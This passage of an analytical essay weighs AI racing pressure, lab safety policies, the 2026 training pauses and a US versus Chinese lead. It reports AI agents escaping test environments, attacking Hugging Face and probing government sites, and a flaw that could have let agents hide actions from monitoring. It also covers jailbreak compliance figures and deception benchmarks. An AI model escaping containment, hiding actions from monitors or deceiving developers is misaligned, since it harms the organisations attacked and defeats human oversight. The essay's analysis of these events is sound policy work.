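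The players could see their rival's previous choice, progress and accumulated risk, whereas AI companies often hide how far they have got. Companies can also talk and make agreements, which the players couldn't, and their engineers, lawyers and boards may have months to consider a decision. A careless company may also face lawsuits and new laws. Governments differ even more from the players, since they can change the rules during the race. The experiment therefore makes it plausible that rivals copy each other's risks, but only the companies' own conduct can show how often they do.

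### Testing time and safety documents

In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests from months to days to keep its competitive edge. Testers had six months with GPT-4 before its release in 2023, while some had less than a week with o3. OpenAI said it had made testing more efficient, partly through automation. That could be true of routine checks, but one GPT-4 tester told the newspaper that some dangerous capabilities were found only after two months of testing.

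Developers normally publish a model card or system card with a new model, describing what they tested and found. Google published its card for Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks after making the model available in March 2025. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a card and published one in August. Rivalry may explain why these models came out before their cards. But writing up finished tests doesn't take long, so a card missing at release suggests either that the tests were unfinished or that the company didn't consider the card important.

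Anthropic offers a smaller example of the same tension. In a public log of changes to its safety policy, Anthropic (2026) admits that in 2024 it completed a round of tests three days late. It then extended the time allowed between rounds from three months to six, to avoid rushed, lower-quality work. The change gave testers more time for each round, but it also meant a model could go longer without being retested.

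California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act now requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, and OpenAI has issued a document explaining how its practices fit that law and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. A company that publishes on time may be doing so because the law requires it, so publishing on time is weaker evidence of voluntary care than it was in 2024.

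The race with China has also affected how long the American government has to review new models. In May 2026 Trump was due to sign an executive order with a 90-day window for reviewing frontier models before release. He postponed it after objections from industry and from his former adviser David Sacks, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026). The version he signed in June allowed 30 days. He said he refused the earlier text because "We're leading China, we're leading everybody," and he wanted nothing to get in the way (binarybreakaway, *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing*, 2026).

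This is unusually direct evidence of racing pressure, since a president cited the lead over China and then accepted a review period a third as long as planned. But the companies had a reason to object even without China, because they lose revenue every month that the release of a finished model is delayed. The order still revived a kind of government review that Trump had abolished 17 months earlier.

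### Clauses about rivals

OpenAI uses its Preparedness Framework to decide which dangerous capabilities call for which safeguards. In April 2025, it added a clause that lets it adjust its own requirements if another developer releases "a high-risk system without comparable safeguards" (*Updating our Preparedness Framework*).

OpenAI attached four conditions to the adjustment. It must first confirm rigorously that the risks in the world have changed. It must also acknowledge the adjustment publicly, judge that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than its rival's.

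The clause makes most sense for misuse. If criminals can already get help with a cyberattack from a rival's model, they gain little from a second model that offers the same help, and OpenAI would lose customers by withholding it. The argument is much weaker for loss of control, because each additional uncontrolled system could cause a disaster by itself.

Staying more protective than a rival is also a low standard if the rival has hardly any safeguards. If every company adopted the same clause and stayed just above the least careful developer, that developer would in effect set the standard for the industry, even though none of the others had wanted to lower it. The requirement to acknowledge any change publicly is valuable because outsiders would at least learn that standards were falling.

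Some critics think the clause matters less than the looseness of the whole policy. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the revision, argues that it "isn't much of a commitment", partly because OpenAI doesn't specify how sure it must be that its safeguards work. With that much discretion, OpenAI may not need to cite a rival's conduct at all.

### Anthropic's changed pledge

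The Responsible Scaling Policy that Anthropic published in 2023 sorted models into AI Safety Levels, with stricter precautions for more dangerous capabilities. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the company's statement that this system implicitly required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures fell behind. The quoted sentence did not make the pause depend on what other companies did.

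Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, dropped this commitment. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the July update, attributes the change to a collective action problem. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead with weak protections, the least careful companies "would set the pace" and responsible ones would lose the ability to do safety research. It says this situation "has not yet arisen" but is likely enough to prepare for.

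The policy now lists Anthropic's own plans beside its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic expects to meet its industry-wide recommendation continuously for models that could help people with basic scientific training make chemical or biological weapons. The gap between its plans and its recommendations is wider for models that could automate AI research. Anthropic recommends that developers of these models make a strong case that even a leading state couldn't cause a catastrophe with a stolen model, which would probably require security at about the fourth of RAND's five levels. Anthropic itself promises ambitious security research, complete logs of critical development work, regular tests of its models' behaviour and published risk reports with outside review. It could carry out all of these substantial measures and still fall short of the security it recommends.

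Anthropic has also made some commitments that apply only when it is confident that other relevant developers are taking the same precautions. Semafor reported in February that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* identifies another reason for the change. Under the old policy, Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a dangerous threshold, because doing so could trigger very costly precautions or even a pause. Two weeks before the new policy took effect, Anthropic wrote that it was becoming "increasingly difficult" to rule out that its models had crossed one such threshold, a particular level of ability in AI research. It judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not, but admitted that the assessment was more subjective than it would like.

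Even a company without rivals would have this reason, because nobody wants to stop work over a doubtful test. Competition made the incentive stronger, because a company that stopped would lose ground to its rivals.

People disagree about how firm the original promise was. Holden Karnofsky, who led the development of the new version, writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that earlier versions already allowed Anthropic to revise key commitments if other developers didn't adopt similar ones. He accepts that people could easily get the impression that Anthropic had made a binding promise to pause even if others didn't, and says Anthropic is responsible for that. A LessWrong commenter on the post notes that an earlier essay on such policies referred to delaying development "if needed", with no exception for what other groups did.

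Anthropic clarified in April 2026 that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks this appropriate, but rivals and the public can't rely on that as they could have relied on a promise. A commitment to match others' precautions may be more useful to a rival that also wants to slow down, provided each company can check what the other is doing.

### Chinese laboratories

Chinese companies publish less about how they test for catastrophic risks, so the comparison is uneven. Since 2023, Chinese law has required companies to assess the security of generative AI services and register them with the authorities before offering them to the public. Most of the required checks concern a model's output, including political content that the government forbids. These checks can delay a release considerably without showing whether the model would help someone build a weapon or escape its developers' control.

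Chinese institutions have also responded to those dangers. In December 2024, 17 companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed voluntary safety commitments, one of which was to test their models for dangerous behaviour. In July 2025 the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a framework for managing frontier risks, with thresholds similar in kind to those of American companies. A research institute's framework doesn't bind DeepSeek or Moonshot, but it gives Chinese developers a domestic example to follow if they choose.

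Tests of a finished model are more informative than signed commitments. In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, reported that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for getting around its safeguards, compared with 8% for the American models tested. The centre has an interest in making Chinese models look bad, and the results cover only one Chinese company's models from 2025, but a gap that large is hard to attribute entirely to the choice of test.

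DeepSeek published a detailed account of R1's safety in the journal *Nature* that same month, eight months after releasing the model, so American companies aren't the only ones to publish safety documents late. The delay may matter more for a model that anyone can download, because the developer can't withdraw it or fix its safeguards once copies have spread.

The smaller Chinese companies need to release new models quickly to attract investors. This is racing pressure in a broad sense, but they may be competing mainly with other Chinese start-ups rather than with American laboratories. Slow releases are not always a sign of caution either, since Zhipu's were reportedly delayed by a lack of chips.

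This evidence does not show that Chinese laboratories are less safe internally. Much of what outsiders know about dangerous behaviour at OpenAI and Anthropic comes from the companies' own disclosures and from evaluators they let in. A Chinese company that had a similar accident and did not disclose it would look safer than either.

### The pauses and delays of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, broke out of a closed environment during a test of their hacking skills and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In August, Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI had paused frontier training and shifted resources towards safety. OpenAI said it stopped one kind of training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run until 28 August.

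The next pause came in September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* instead links the pause to the discovery that agents had been probing government websites in unexpected ways. In both accounts, OpenAI had found its models doing things it had not authorised.

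OpenAI then had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents found unknown software flaws and badly configured services that let them escape, move between systems and reach the internet. The company fixed these weaknesses, tightened its network and resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after stopping, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*.

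An incident is the best explanation for both pauses. OpenAI stopped activities it had failed to contain and restarted them once it had fixed the security weaknesses it knew about. Rivalry, if it played a part, probably affected how soon the company restarted. On 22 October the evaluators METR and Redwood Research said that an earlier pilot review had found further weaknesses, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed all those affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). A company under less pressure might have waited for the evaluators to verify the fixes, although the repairs may have needed only 11 days.

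Anthropic's summer pause had a similar cause. At the end of July it disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations' systems during badly configured tests. In August it said it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks.

In late September the *Wall Street Journal* reported, according to Reuters, that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorised tasks. This was a bigger sacrifice than interrupting training, because OpenAI had intended to sell the model within weeks. Mark Zuckerberg said the same month that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, but he implied that the industry didn't need to slow down. Meta published too little about the delay for outsiders to judge whether safety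 was the main reason or the model wasn't ready.

Fear of liability probably strengthened the case for caution. OpenAI has informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, and some of them might sue. An official at the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business practices, confirmed in September that the agency was investigating the leading laboratories. These risks give a company reason to stop an embarrassing activity even if its rivals don't. The participants in the experiment faced no comparable risks.

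Regulation directly caused one interruption. According to the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think-tank, the Trump administration applied export controls to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models in June, which forced the company to withdraw them from public access. The controls followed alarm about what hackers could do with Mythos. The withdrawal is weak evidence of what Anthropic would have done by choice.

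Competitors didn't obviously slow down in response to one another. OpenAI's and Anthropic's summer pauses overlapped, but each company was dealing with its own accidents. OpenAI's rivals kept bringing out products while it made repairs during its September pause. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 two days after the pause began, and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon the day before it ended. Both companies must have trained those models earlier, so the dates don't show how fast they were training during the pause.

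Anthropic decided on 30 November to put off pre-training its next model. This goes further than a repair, because it delays the start of a more capable system. Nine months earlier, the company had withdrawn its pledge to pause.

This record suggests that companies will accept a delay of days or weeks after an accident, even if their competitors don't slow down. That contradicts the strongest claim about racing pressure, that no laboratory will slow down unless all of them do. Such a short delay uses up only part of a lead measured in months, though OpenAI still complained that it had lost ground because of its September pause. Nobody has yet shown that a laboratory would accept a delay of a year while its competitors continued.

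### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord is one page long and voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding".

The signatories agreed to four layers of control. Each company will monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, especially in areas such as cybersecurity and biological weapons. An internal team will check that this monitoring works. An outside auditor or evaluator will make its own assessment, and an independent committee of the board will receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems. The wording, which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*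 (2026) quotes at length, includes a promise that models will not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". The companies probably included this promise because of the summer's accidents.

The Accord does not limit how fast a company trains or how soon it releases a model, so a laboratory could comply fully while doing its largest training run as fast as its chips allow. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing. Gan expects no slowdown but accepts that audits could lower the risk by improving companies' safety work.

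How much they improve it will depend on the auditors. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the government has not appointed a common auditor and that there is no single method of testing, although the companies have agreed to meet regularly to set standards. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors. Her firm sells such assessments and would gain from stricter requirements for assessors, but her concern is reasonable when a company can choose and pay its own auditors.

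The arrangement, which no Chinese company signed, also does little to help rivals trust one another. Auditors report to the audited company's board committee, so a competitor that wanted proof of restraint before slowing down wouldn't get it from them.

Trump followed the Accord on 4 October with a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. It is due to report on the risks and opportunities of AI within 120 days, according to a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

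Officials and the companies agreed on the first deadlines when they met on 3 December. By 31 December 2026, each company is to set up its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce how it will introduce its controls. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and that the companies "will aim to" have their board committees meet by the same date. The Accord leaves open the possibility of turning these steps into law.

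## Whether an American or a Chinese lead would be better

The main reason to prefer an American lead is that American courts, elections and newspapers can restrain whoever controls transformative AI, whereas China's ruling party answers to no independent body. Most people who doubt this preference accept that China is more repressive, but they question whether American institutions would survive such a concentration of power, or think a party preoccupied with control might stop a dangerous system sooner.

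### The case for an American lead

The argument has four premises:

1. The country that leads in transformative AI will largely decide how the world uses it.
2. China's party-state would use it for repression and for entrenchment, which means using AI to make its hold on power permanent.
3. Democracies can notice their mistakes and correct them.
4. Western researchers do more work on keeping AI under control, so a Western leader is less likely to lose control of it.

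If all four are true, even people who live in neither country have a reason to want an American lead.

Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) is the fullest statement of this case by a frontier laboratory. Anthropic expects transformative AI to exist by 2028 and argues that the political system in which it first appears will shape the rules for everyone else. Authoritarian governments have always depended on people to watch and arrest their opponents, which has limited repression, but AI could do much of that work. Anthropic points to Xinjiang, in western China, where security agencies already combine facial recognition, biometric records and monitoring of communications to control ethnic minorities. It adds that China has sold such technology to other autocratic governments, which have used it to suppress dissent.

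Leopold Aschenbrenner extended the argument to armies in *Situational Awareness*, his 2024 essay series. Soldiers can overthrow a dictator or refuse to fire on a crowd, but robots built to obey him would do neither. Aschenbrenner also wanted the democracies' lead to be long enough to leave time for safety work.

The American government talks less about democracy and more about national advantage. Its 2025 AI plan says that the country with the largest AI industry will set global standards and gain the economic and military benefits. In September 2026, House Speaker Mike Johnson said a moratorium would make the United States lose its edge over China, and Treasury Secretary Bessent said laboratories should be accountable for what they create but that the country had to stay ahead (Qi, 2026, *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*). National advantage is a good reason for an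 American to want an American lead, but it gives a Brazilian or an Indian no reason to want one, whereas Anthropic at least tries to persuade them.

### Anthropic's two scenarios

Anthropic imagines two versions of 2028. In one, Washington has tightened its chip controls and stopped most distillation, and American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese ones. When an American laboratory makes a big advance, China does not match it until 2029 or 2030. Democracies use that time to secure their computer systems and agree on rules for AI. Most of the world economy runs on American models, and the United States has enough leverage to get Beijing to cooperate on AI governance.

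In the other version, Washington has left the loopholes open and Chinese models are only a few months behind. China puts its slightly weaker models to use in its economy, armed forces and hacking operations faster than America does. Cheap Chinese models and data centres spread through poorer countries, which gives the Communist Party influence there.

Anthropic's most concrete evidence that being first matters is its own model, Claude Mythos Preview, which can find flaws in software and combine them into an attack. With access to the model, the makers of the Firefox browser fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. If a Chinese laboratory had built such a model first, the Chinese Communist Party could have used it to break into American infrastructure before anyone repaired the flaws. A lead of a few months was enough to provide this advantage.

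The scenarios are less informative about a Chinese lead, because China leads in neither of them. Anthropic warns at the start that China might overtake America, but in the detailed version China is still slightly behind. The paper therefore compares a long American lead with a short one. It also has no scenario in which an American government or company abuses its position. People disagree most about whether that would happen, and the paper assumes it would not.

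Anthropic would gain commercially from the policies it recommends. It asks the government to close the gaps in chip controls, clarify in law that distillation attacks are illegal and promote American AI abroad. These measures would all hurt Chinese companies that sell competing models more cheaply. The argument could still be right, but a company in this position is likely to describe the danger from its competitors more fully than the danger from itself.

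### Whether repression depends on a lead

The Chinese Communist Party may not need the world's best AI to continue its well-documented repression. China built the surveillance system in Xinjiang with technology far behind today's frontier, and a year-old model can search private messages for signs of dissent nearly as well as a new one. An American lead would therefore delay automated repression inside China by roughly the length of the lead. A shortage of chips might delay it more, since monitoring more than a billion people takes a lot of computing power.

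A Chinese lead would matter more to people outside China if Beijing used it to control them. Critics of Amodei's views on China say he confuses authoritarian governments with aggressive ones. A government can treat its own citizens brutally and still leave other countries alone. China has not fought a major war since it invaded Vietnam in 1979. The United States has fought several since then, including one with Iran that began in February 2026.

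This comparison is fair, but China may have fought fewer wars partly because the United States was strong enough to deter it. A decisive lead in AI would remove that restraint, so China's past behaviour is weak evidence of what it would do with one. China claims Taiwan and has not ruled out taking it by force, and it has territorial disputes with several of its other neighbours.

### Mistakes and accidents

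Some specialists support the claim that China corrects its mistakes badly. In Patel's *Xi Jinping’s paranoid approach to AGI, debt crisis, & Politburo politics*, a podcast interview from May 2025, the political scientist Victor Shih describes how much now depends on Xi personally. The party's top leaders used to be close enough in rank to the general secretary to argue with him, and they sometimes overruled him. Xi has moved most decisions into small committees that he chairs, where nearly everyone else is his junior. Officials who stall risk being purged. Experts often brief the leadership, and Shih thinks Xi is probably better prepared than American leaders, but nobody in the room will tell him he is wrong.

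American institutions have their own weaknesses. Polls repeatedly find that Americans are sceptical of AI, yet Congress has passed no major law on its safety. In early 2026 the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let it use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. People fear this sort of conduct from Beijing. But Anthropic could publicly refuse and sue the government, and no Chinese company could realistically challenge the Communist Party that way.

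A deeper objection appears in *Why should I assume CCP AGI is worse than USG AGI*, a discussion on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers. (CCP is the Chinese Communist Party and USG is the US government.) One participant argues that superintelligence would destroy a democracy from within, because the group that controlled it would have a decisive advantage over everyone else in the country. Courts and elections restrain a president largely because soldiers and officials will refuse some orders. An AI that could replace those people would free an American president from this restraint, as it would a Chinese one. Anthropic and Aschenbrenner rely on the same reasoning when they warn about dictators, so they can't easily reject it.

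Even so, an American leader who wanted permanent power would have to defeat judges, state governments, rival politicians and the press before AI made them irrelevant, and some of them would notice the attempt. Xi has already removed most of the equivalent obstacles. This difference makes entrenchment less likely under an American lead, but nobody has a good way to measure how much less. The risk also depends on whether a company or the government holds the American lead, because different institutions restrain each of them.

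The West's advantage in safety research is easier to document. According to Anthropic, only three of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025, and none had disclosed tests for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks. But a May 2024 report by the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI, cited by a participant in the LessWrong discussion, counted nearly 15 Chinese technical papers a month on frontier AI safety and identified 11 main research groups.

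Western scientists also publish much of their safety research, so a leading Chinese project could use it. The main question is whether the leading project would take the time to do so. The United States is ahead today, so it would probably be close behind any Chinese project that took the lead, and the race would likely be dangerously tight. That is a good reason to be wary of a Chinese lead, but it applies equally to a narrow American one.

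### What a permanent Chinese lead might mean

Some people care most about what would happen if the leader's power lasted for centuries. *How good would a CCP-dominated AI future be*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, considers this possibility. Its author, who is not American, supports a US lead but worries that this preference may come from having American friends.

The author judges the future mainly by how well people's lives would go, and concedes that someone who values democracy or human rights for their own sake would be more pessimistic. By the author's standard, life under a permanent Chinese regime might be fairly good. The party censors and imprisons people partly because it fears losing power. If superintelligence made rebellion impossible and everyone knew it, the party might tolerate more criticism and protest. AI might also run a planned economy well enough to avoid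 disasters such as the Great Leap Forward, Mao's industrial campaign, which caused a famine and killed tens of millions of people.

The author has only modest confidence in this, because secure dictatorships have rarely relaxed their control. The larger worry is that a merely decent future would lose most of what was possible, and that loss could be enormous if humanity settled other planets. Over recent centuries people have come to give more weight to the interests of women, peasants, ethnic minorities and animals, and the author thinks most of that progress began in the West. A society that is open to strange ideas and able to act on them has a better chance of making further progress. Taiwan shares much of China's culture but is liberal and democratic, which suggests that the problem is the Communist Party's system of government.

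One reader objected that the essay assumes the party's values will stay as they are, although China's leaders have changed their outlook radically more than once in the past century. They have, but the biggest of those changes came after Mao died and other leaders took power. If AI let one faction choose all its own successors, similar changes would be much less likely.

Another reader argued that a nominally communist party is more likely than American capitalists to share the wealth AI creates. The capitalists who own the AI companies might keep nearly everything and give everyone else only a basic income, which the owners could withdraw at will. The author agreed that the party might be more generous, but worried that any state would neglect people whose labour it no longer needed unless they had political power. Neither country's present conduct settles the matter, since the United States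 has long been rich enough to end severe poverty at home and has not done so, while Xi has warned that generous welfare makes people lazy.

Another dispute was about whose moral beliefs are more dangerous. One reader pointed out that belief in eternal punishment is more common in the West. A researcher replied with a survey that had more than 1,000 respondents after careless answers were excluded. About 16–19% of the Chinese respondents consistently supported punishing some people with unbearable pain forever, compared with 10–14% of the Americans. The researcher conceded that online surveys are unreliable on such abstract questions. Even if the numbers are right, a difference of a few percentage points between two publics is weak evidence of what the people in charge of an AI would do.

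Most of these arguments rely on broad claims about national character, and some of the evidence is poor. The essay notes that Chinese people give 0.03% of national income to charity and Americans 1.44%, but puts little weight on the comparison. A reader adds that many Chinese people expect families or the government to do what charities do in the West. The essay's argument about institutions is much stronger. People who are free to argue, organise and vote can discover that their country was wrong about something important, whatever they currently believe.

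### Why the party wants brakes

Shih's interview also contains the best argument on the other side. He thinks the party fears that a foreign enemy or a rival inside the party will use AI to take power from it, so it wants to be able to stop the technology at any time. He paraphrases a Davos speech in which Ding Xuexiang, the vice-premier who oversees technology, said that China should invest in AI but couldn't go all out without knowing where the brakes were.

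Shih expects the Chinese Communist Party to place people in every government agency and company that uses advanced AI, with authority to shut it down. He is "all but certain" that DeepSeek's headquarters already has such a person, because every major Chinese internet company does. On this view, people who fear an uncontrollable AI have an unexpected reason to trust the party, because it doesn't tolerate rivals for power and a superintelligence that escaped control would be one.

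But Shih's example of a reason to shut a model down was that it produced material about Falun Gong, a banned religious movement, faster than the censors could remove it. Censors can recognise forbidden text immediately, but they might see nothing if a model hid its abilities or quietly copied itself to another company's computers. The officials watching for dissent would need different training and tools to catch that, and Shih doesn't describe anyone providing them.

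The Chinese Communist Party's desire to keep control can make its judgement worse. Shih says the party will accept bad policy, even deaths, if a better policy would mean giving up some control, for example by making scientists more independent. If independent scientists are the people most likely to notice that an AI is deceiving its developers, a party that limits their independence will be slower to learn of the danger. Shih also says Xi cares about technology mainly because of competition with the United States, which he wants to win. After DeepSeek's success in early 2025, officials encouraged companies to adopt its models as fast as possible.

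Because the party fears losing control, it would probably stop an AI that it recognised as a threat, but this fear gives little reason to expect that the party would recognise the threat in time.

### What Beijing has been willing to stop

China has shown that it will sacrifice business for other goals. In November 2020 regulators halted the stock market listing of Ant Group, a financial company, two days before trading was due to start. It would have been the largest listing in history. The next year the government banned companies from tutoring children in school subjects for profit, which destroyed most of a large industry. An American president would have struggled to do either so quickly.

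There are similar signs in AI. Chinese courts have ruled that companies can't dismiss workers just because AI can do their jobs, and the government has publicised the rulings. Companies will buy less AI if they must keep paying the people it was meant to replace, so the rulings reduce revenue Chinese developers badly need. Private investors put $12.4 billion into Chinese AI in 2025, compared with $285.9 billion in the United States. In July 2026 China also introduced rules for AI services that imitate human companions, and the *South China Morning Post* reported that ByteDance and Alibaba would disable some of their humanlike agents as the deadline approached.

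Beijing's refusal to import Nvidia's H200 chips is the most striking case, because Chinese laboratories need those chips to catch up. But a government determined to win might also put its own chip industry first if it expected the contest to last 20 years.

All these measures restrained private companies for the sake of jobs, social order or self-reliance, and none made the state give up a capability it wanted for itself. They show that Beijing can stop a laboratory and bear the consequences, which matters, but not that it would stop a project it considered vital to national strength. Washington can intervene too, and its export controls forced Anthropic to withdraw two models from public access in June 2026.

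### Bad news and censorship

A government can slow or stop a dangerous technology only if someone reports the danger. The usual objection to Shih's argument is Chernobyl, the Soviet nuclear power station that exploded in 1986. Engineers had discovered three years earlier that lowering the control rods into this type of reactor could briefly increase its power, but the authorities had not corrected the design. The government admitted the accident only after monitors in Sweden detected the radiation. Soviet leaders had good reason to want a safe reactor, but their system discouraged people from reporting and publicising the reactor's faults.

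China has had similar failures. During the Great Leap Forward, local officials greatly exaggerated their harvests, and the state took grain from people who were starving. In January 2020 the police in Wuhan reprimanded Li Wenliang, a doctor who had warned colleagues about the illness later named Covid-19. An engineer at a Chinese laboratory who found something alarming in a model would probably have to report it privately to superiors and hope they passed it on.

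Chinese people can, however, discuss the general dangers of AI fairly openly. The researcher Yaqiu Wang told Lawfare, an American publication on national security law, that censors forbid any discussion of some subjects, such as Xi's personal life and wealth, but leave others open. The risk of losing control of AI is not on the usual lists of banned subjects, though a serious accident at a company the state had praised might be.

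American companies can hide bad news as well, and their employees have shares that would lose value if it came out. But outsiders have more ways to learn of a problem at an American company. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face disclosed the attack within days, and outside evaluators published their own investigation the following month. This is a considerable advantage for the United States, because people have to know about a mistake before they can correct it.

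Some people also claim that censorship teaches Chinese models to lie. They argue that a censored model must learn to avoid or misrepresent certain facts, and might later use that skill against its developers. An audit of DeepSeek found that politically sensitive material often appeared in the model's internal reasoning but not in its answer. But developers could still see the material by reading the reasoning, so the model was hiding it only from users. American models also withhold things they know, such as how to make illegal drugs.

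The available tests don't suggest that Chinese models are unusually deceptive. In a comparison of open models, Zhipu's GLM-5 behaved deceptively in 14.5% of cases, against 47% and 59% for two OpenAI models. In LieCraft, a game in which players hide their roles, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 was the best deceiver, followed by OpenAI's GPT-4o and then Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. However, LieCraft tested models that are now old, and the open-model comparison left out the best American systems. The results are evidence against the claim but don't disprove it, because any skill at deception that censorship encourages might matter only in more capable models.

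### What Chinese officials and scholars say

The people Qi interviewed for the *Global Times*, a newspaper owned by the Communist Party, reject the idea that American leadership protects anyone but Americans. Zhou Mi, a trade researcher at a Chinese government institute, says Americans expect any country that gets ahead to push them down because they assume it would act as they would. Li Yong, of the China Association of International Trade, calls the talk of runaway AI a cover for companies whose huge investments haven't given them an overwhelming lead.

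Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, predicted in the same article that American calls for caution would have no effect because "no company will actually slow down." He was at least partly wrong, since OpenAI's September pause began within days and Anthropic's delay followed in November. Yet his suspicion is understandable, because Amodei asks for both slower development and tighter chip controls on China in a single essay.

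The official position is more restrained. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, said that fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition would hamper the governance of AI and serve nobody's interests. He called for open and inclusive development but did not say what China would do with a lead. Like American officials who speak of defending freedom, he was presenting his country as its government wants it to be seen. None of these statements explains what would prevent a Chinese government with superintelligence from dominating other countries, which is what people outside China most need to know.

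### What the rest of the world thinks

Much of the world has a low opinion of both the United States and China, although supporters of an American lead often say that it would be better for the world. *China Edges Past U.S. in Global Approval Ratings*, by Ray, Vigers and Ritter, reports the results of 2025 surveys in more than 130 countries by Gallup, the American polling company. Median approval was 36% for China's leadership and 31% for America's, while median disapproval was 37% for China's and 48% for America's. In 45% of countries, more people disapproved than approved of each power.

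America's reputation then got worse. Early in 2026 Pew Research Center surveyed 36 countries and found that people saw China more positively than the United States in 25 of them and had more confidence in Xi than in Trump in 22 (*People in Many Countries Now View China More Positively Than the U.S.*, 2026). In Canada, favourable views of the United States fell from 57% in 2023 to 33% in 2026, while favourable views of China rose from 14% to 44%. Across 17 middle-income countries, a median of 75% of people said the United States interferes a great deal or a fair amount in other countries' affairs, compared with 45% for China.

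In a 25-country survey reported in Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025), a median of 37% trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, compared with 27% for China. The European Union was trusted most, at 53%, though it has no laboratory near the lead. People who like a country are also more likely to trust it to regulate AI, so America's advantage over China may have shrunk if opinion of the United States has fallen since the survey.

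More people still say that the American government respects its citizens' freedoms than say the same of the Chinese government. But Pew Research Center found that the gap was closing, mainly because America's reputation had fallen. In Sweden, the share of people who thought the American government respected personal freedom fell from 61% in 2021 to 27% in 2026.

Opinion polls can't show which country would use superintelligence better. Respondents were judging recent events and current leaders, and Gallup's figures for America rise and fall with its presidents. This is partly a point in America's favour, since its voters can replace a leader the world dislikes. But if America gained a decisive advantage, the rest of the world would have to accept whoever was president at the time. The polls do weaken the claim that other countries would willingly accept American rules for AI because America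 is a democracy.

### How large the difference would have to be

On balance the evidence favours an American lead, mainly because American institutions make permanent rule by one party or one person harder and bad news easier to discover. How much risk is worth taking to secure that lead is a separate question. A participant in the LessWrong discussion complains that people ask whether American AI would be safer than Chinese AI but forget to ask how much safer, and gives a hypothetical example in which the chance of catastrophe is 15% if America leads and 22% if China does.

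These numbers are invented, but they help to show what the argument depends on. Suppose the United States has an 80% chance of leading if it makes no special effort, and a 95% chance if it races as hard as it can. The effort raises its chance by 15 percentage points, and an American lead is seven points safer, so the effort lowers the overall risk of catastrophe by

0.15 × 7 ≈ 1 percentage point

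If racing makes a catastrophe more than one point likelier whoever leads, the effort does more harm than good.

This calculation treats every future without a catastrophe as equally good, and the author of the Effective Altruism Forum essay would disagree. Suppose instead that China's lead would let the party rule permanently and that such a future would be worth half as much as one under an American lead. The United States could then accept far more risk to stay ahead. If there is only a one in ten chance that a Chinese lead would become permanent rule, most of that extra allowance disappears:

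| The future under a Chinese lead, if there is no catastrophe | Added risk at which racing stops being worthwhile |
|---|---|
| As good as under an American lead | About 1 percentage point |
| Half as good | About 7 percentage points |
| One chance in ten of being half as good | About 1.6 percentage points |

Someone who wants America to race therefore has to show that the Chinese government is worse, that a Chinese lead would probably become lasting control over other countries, and that an American government with the same power would give it up or share it. Someone who thinks the leader's nationality hardly matters has to show either that a lead is unlikely to last or that unchecked power would corrupt both governments almost equally.

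## Whether a company or a government should hold the lead

People who argue about the lead often compare an American company with the Chinese state. That changes two things at once, the country and the type of owner, so a preference for the company could come from distrust of China or from distrust of governments. There are really four cases:

| Leader | Does it exist? | Who could overrule it |
|---|---|---|
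| American company | Yes, for example OpenAI, Anthropic and Google | Its board, the courts and the government |
| American government project | No known frontier project | Congress, the courts and voters |
| Chinese company | Yes, for example DeepSeek and Alibaba | The Communist Party |
| Chinese state project | No known frontier project | Only the party's own leaders |

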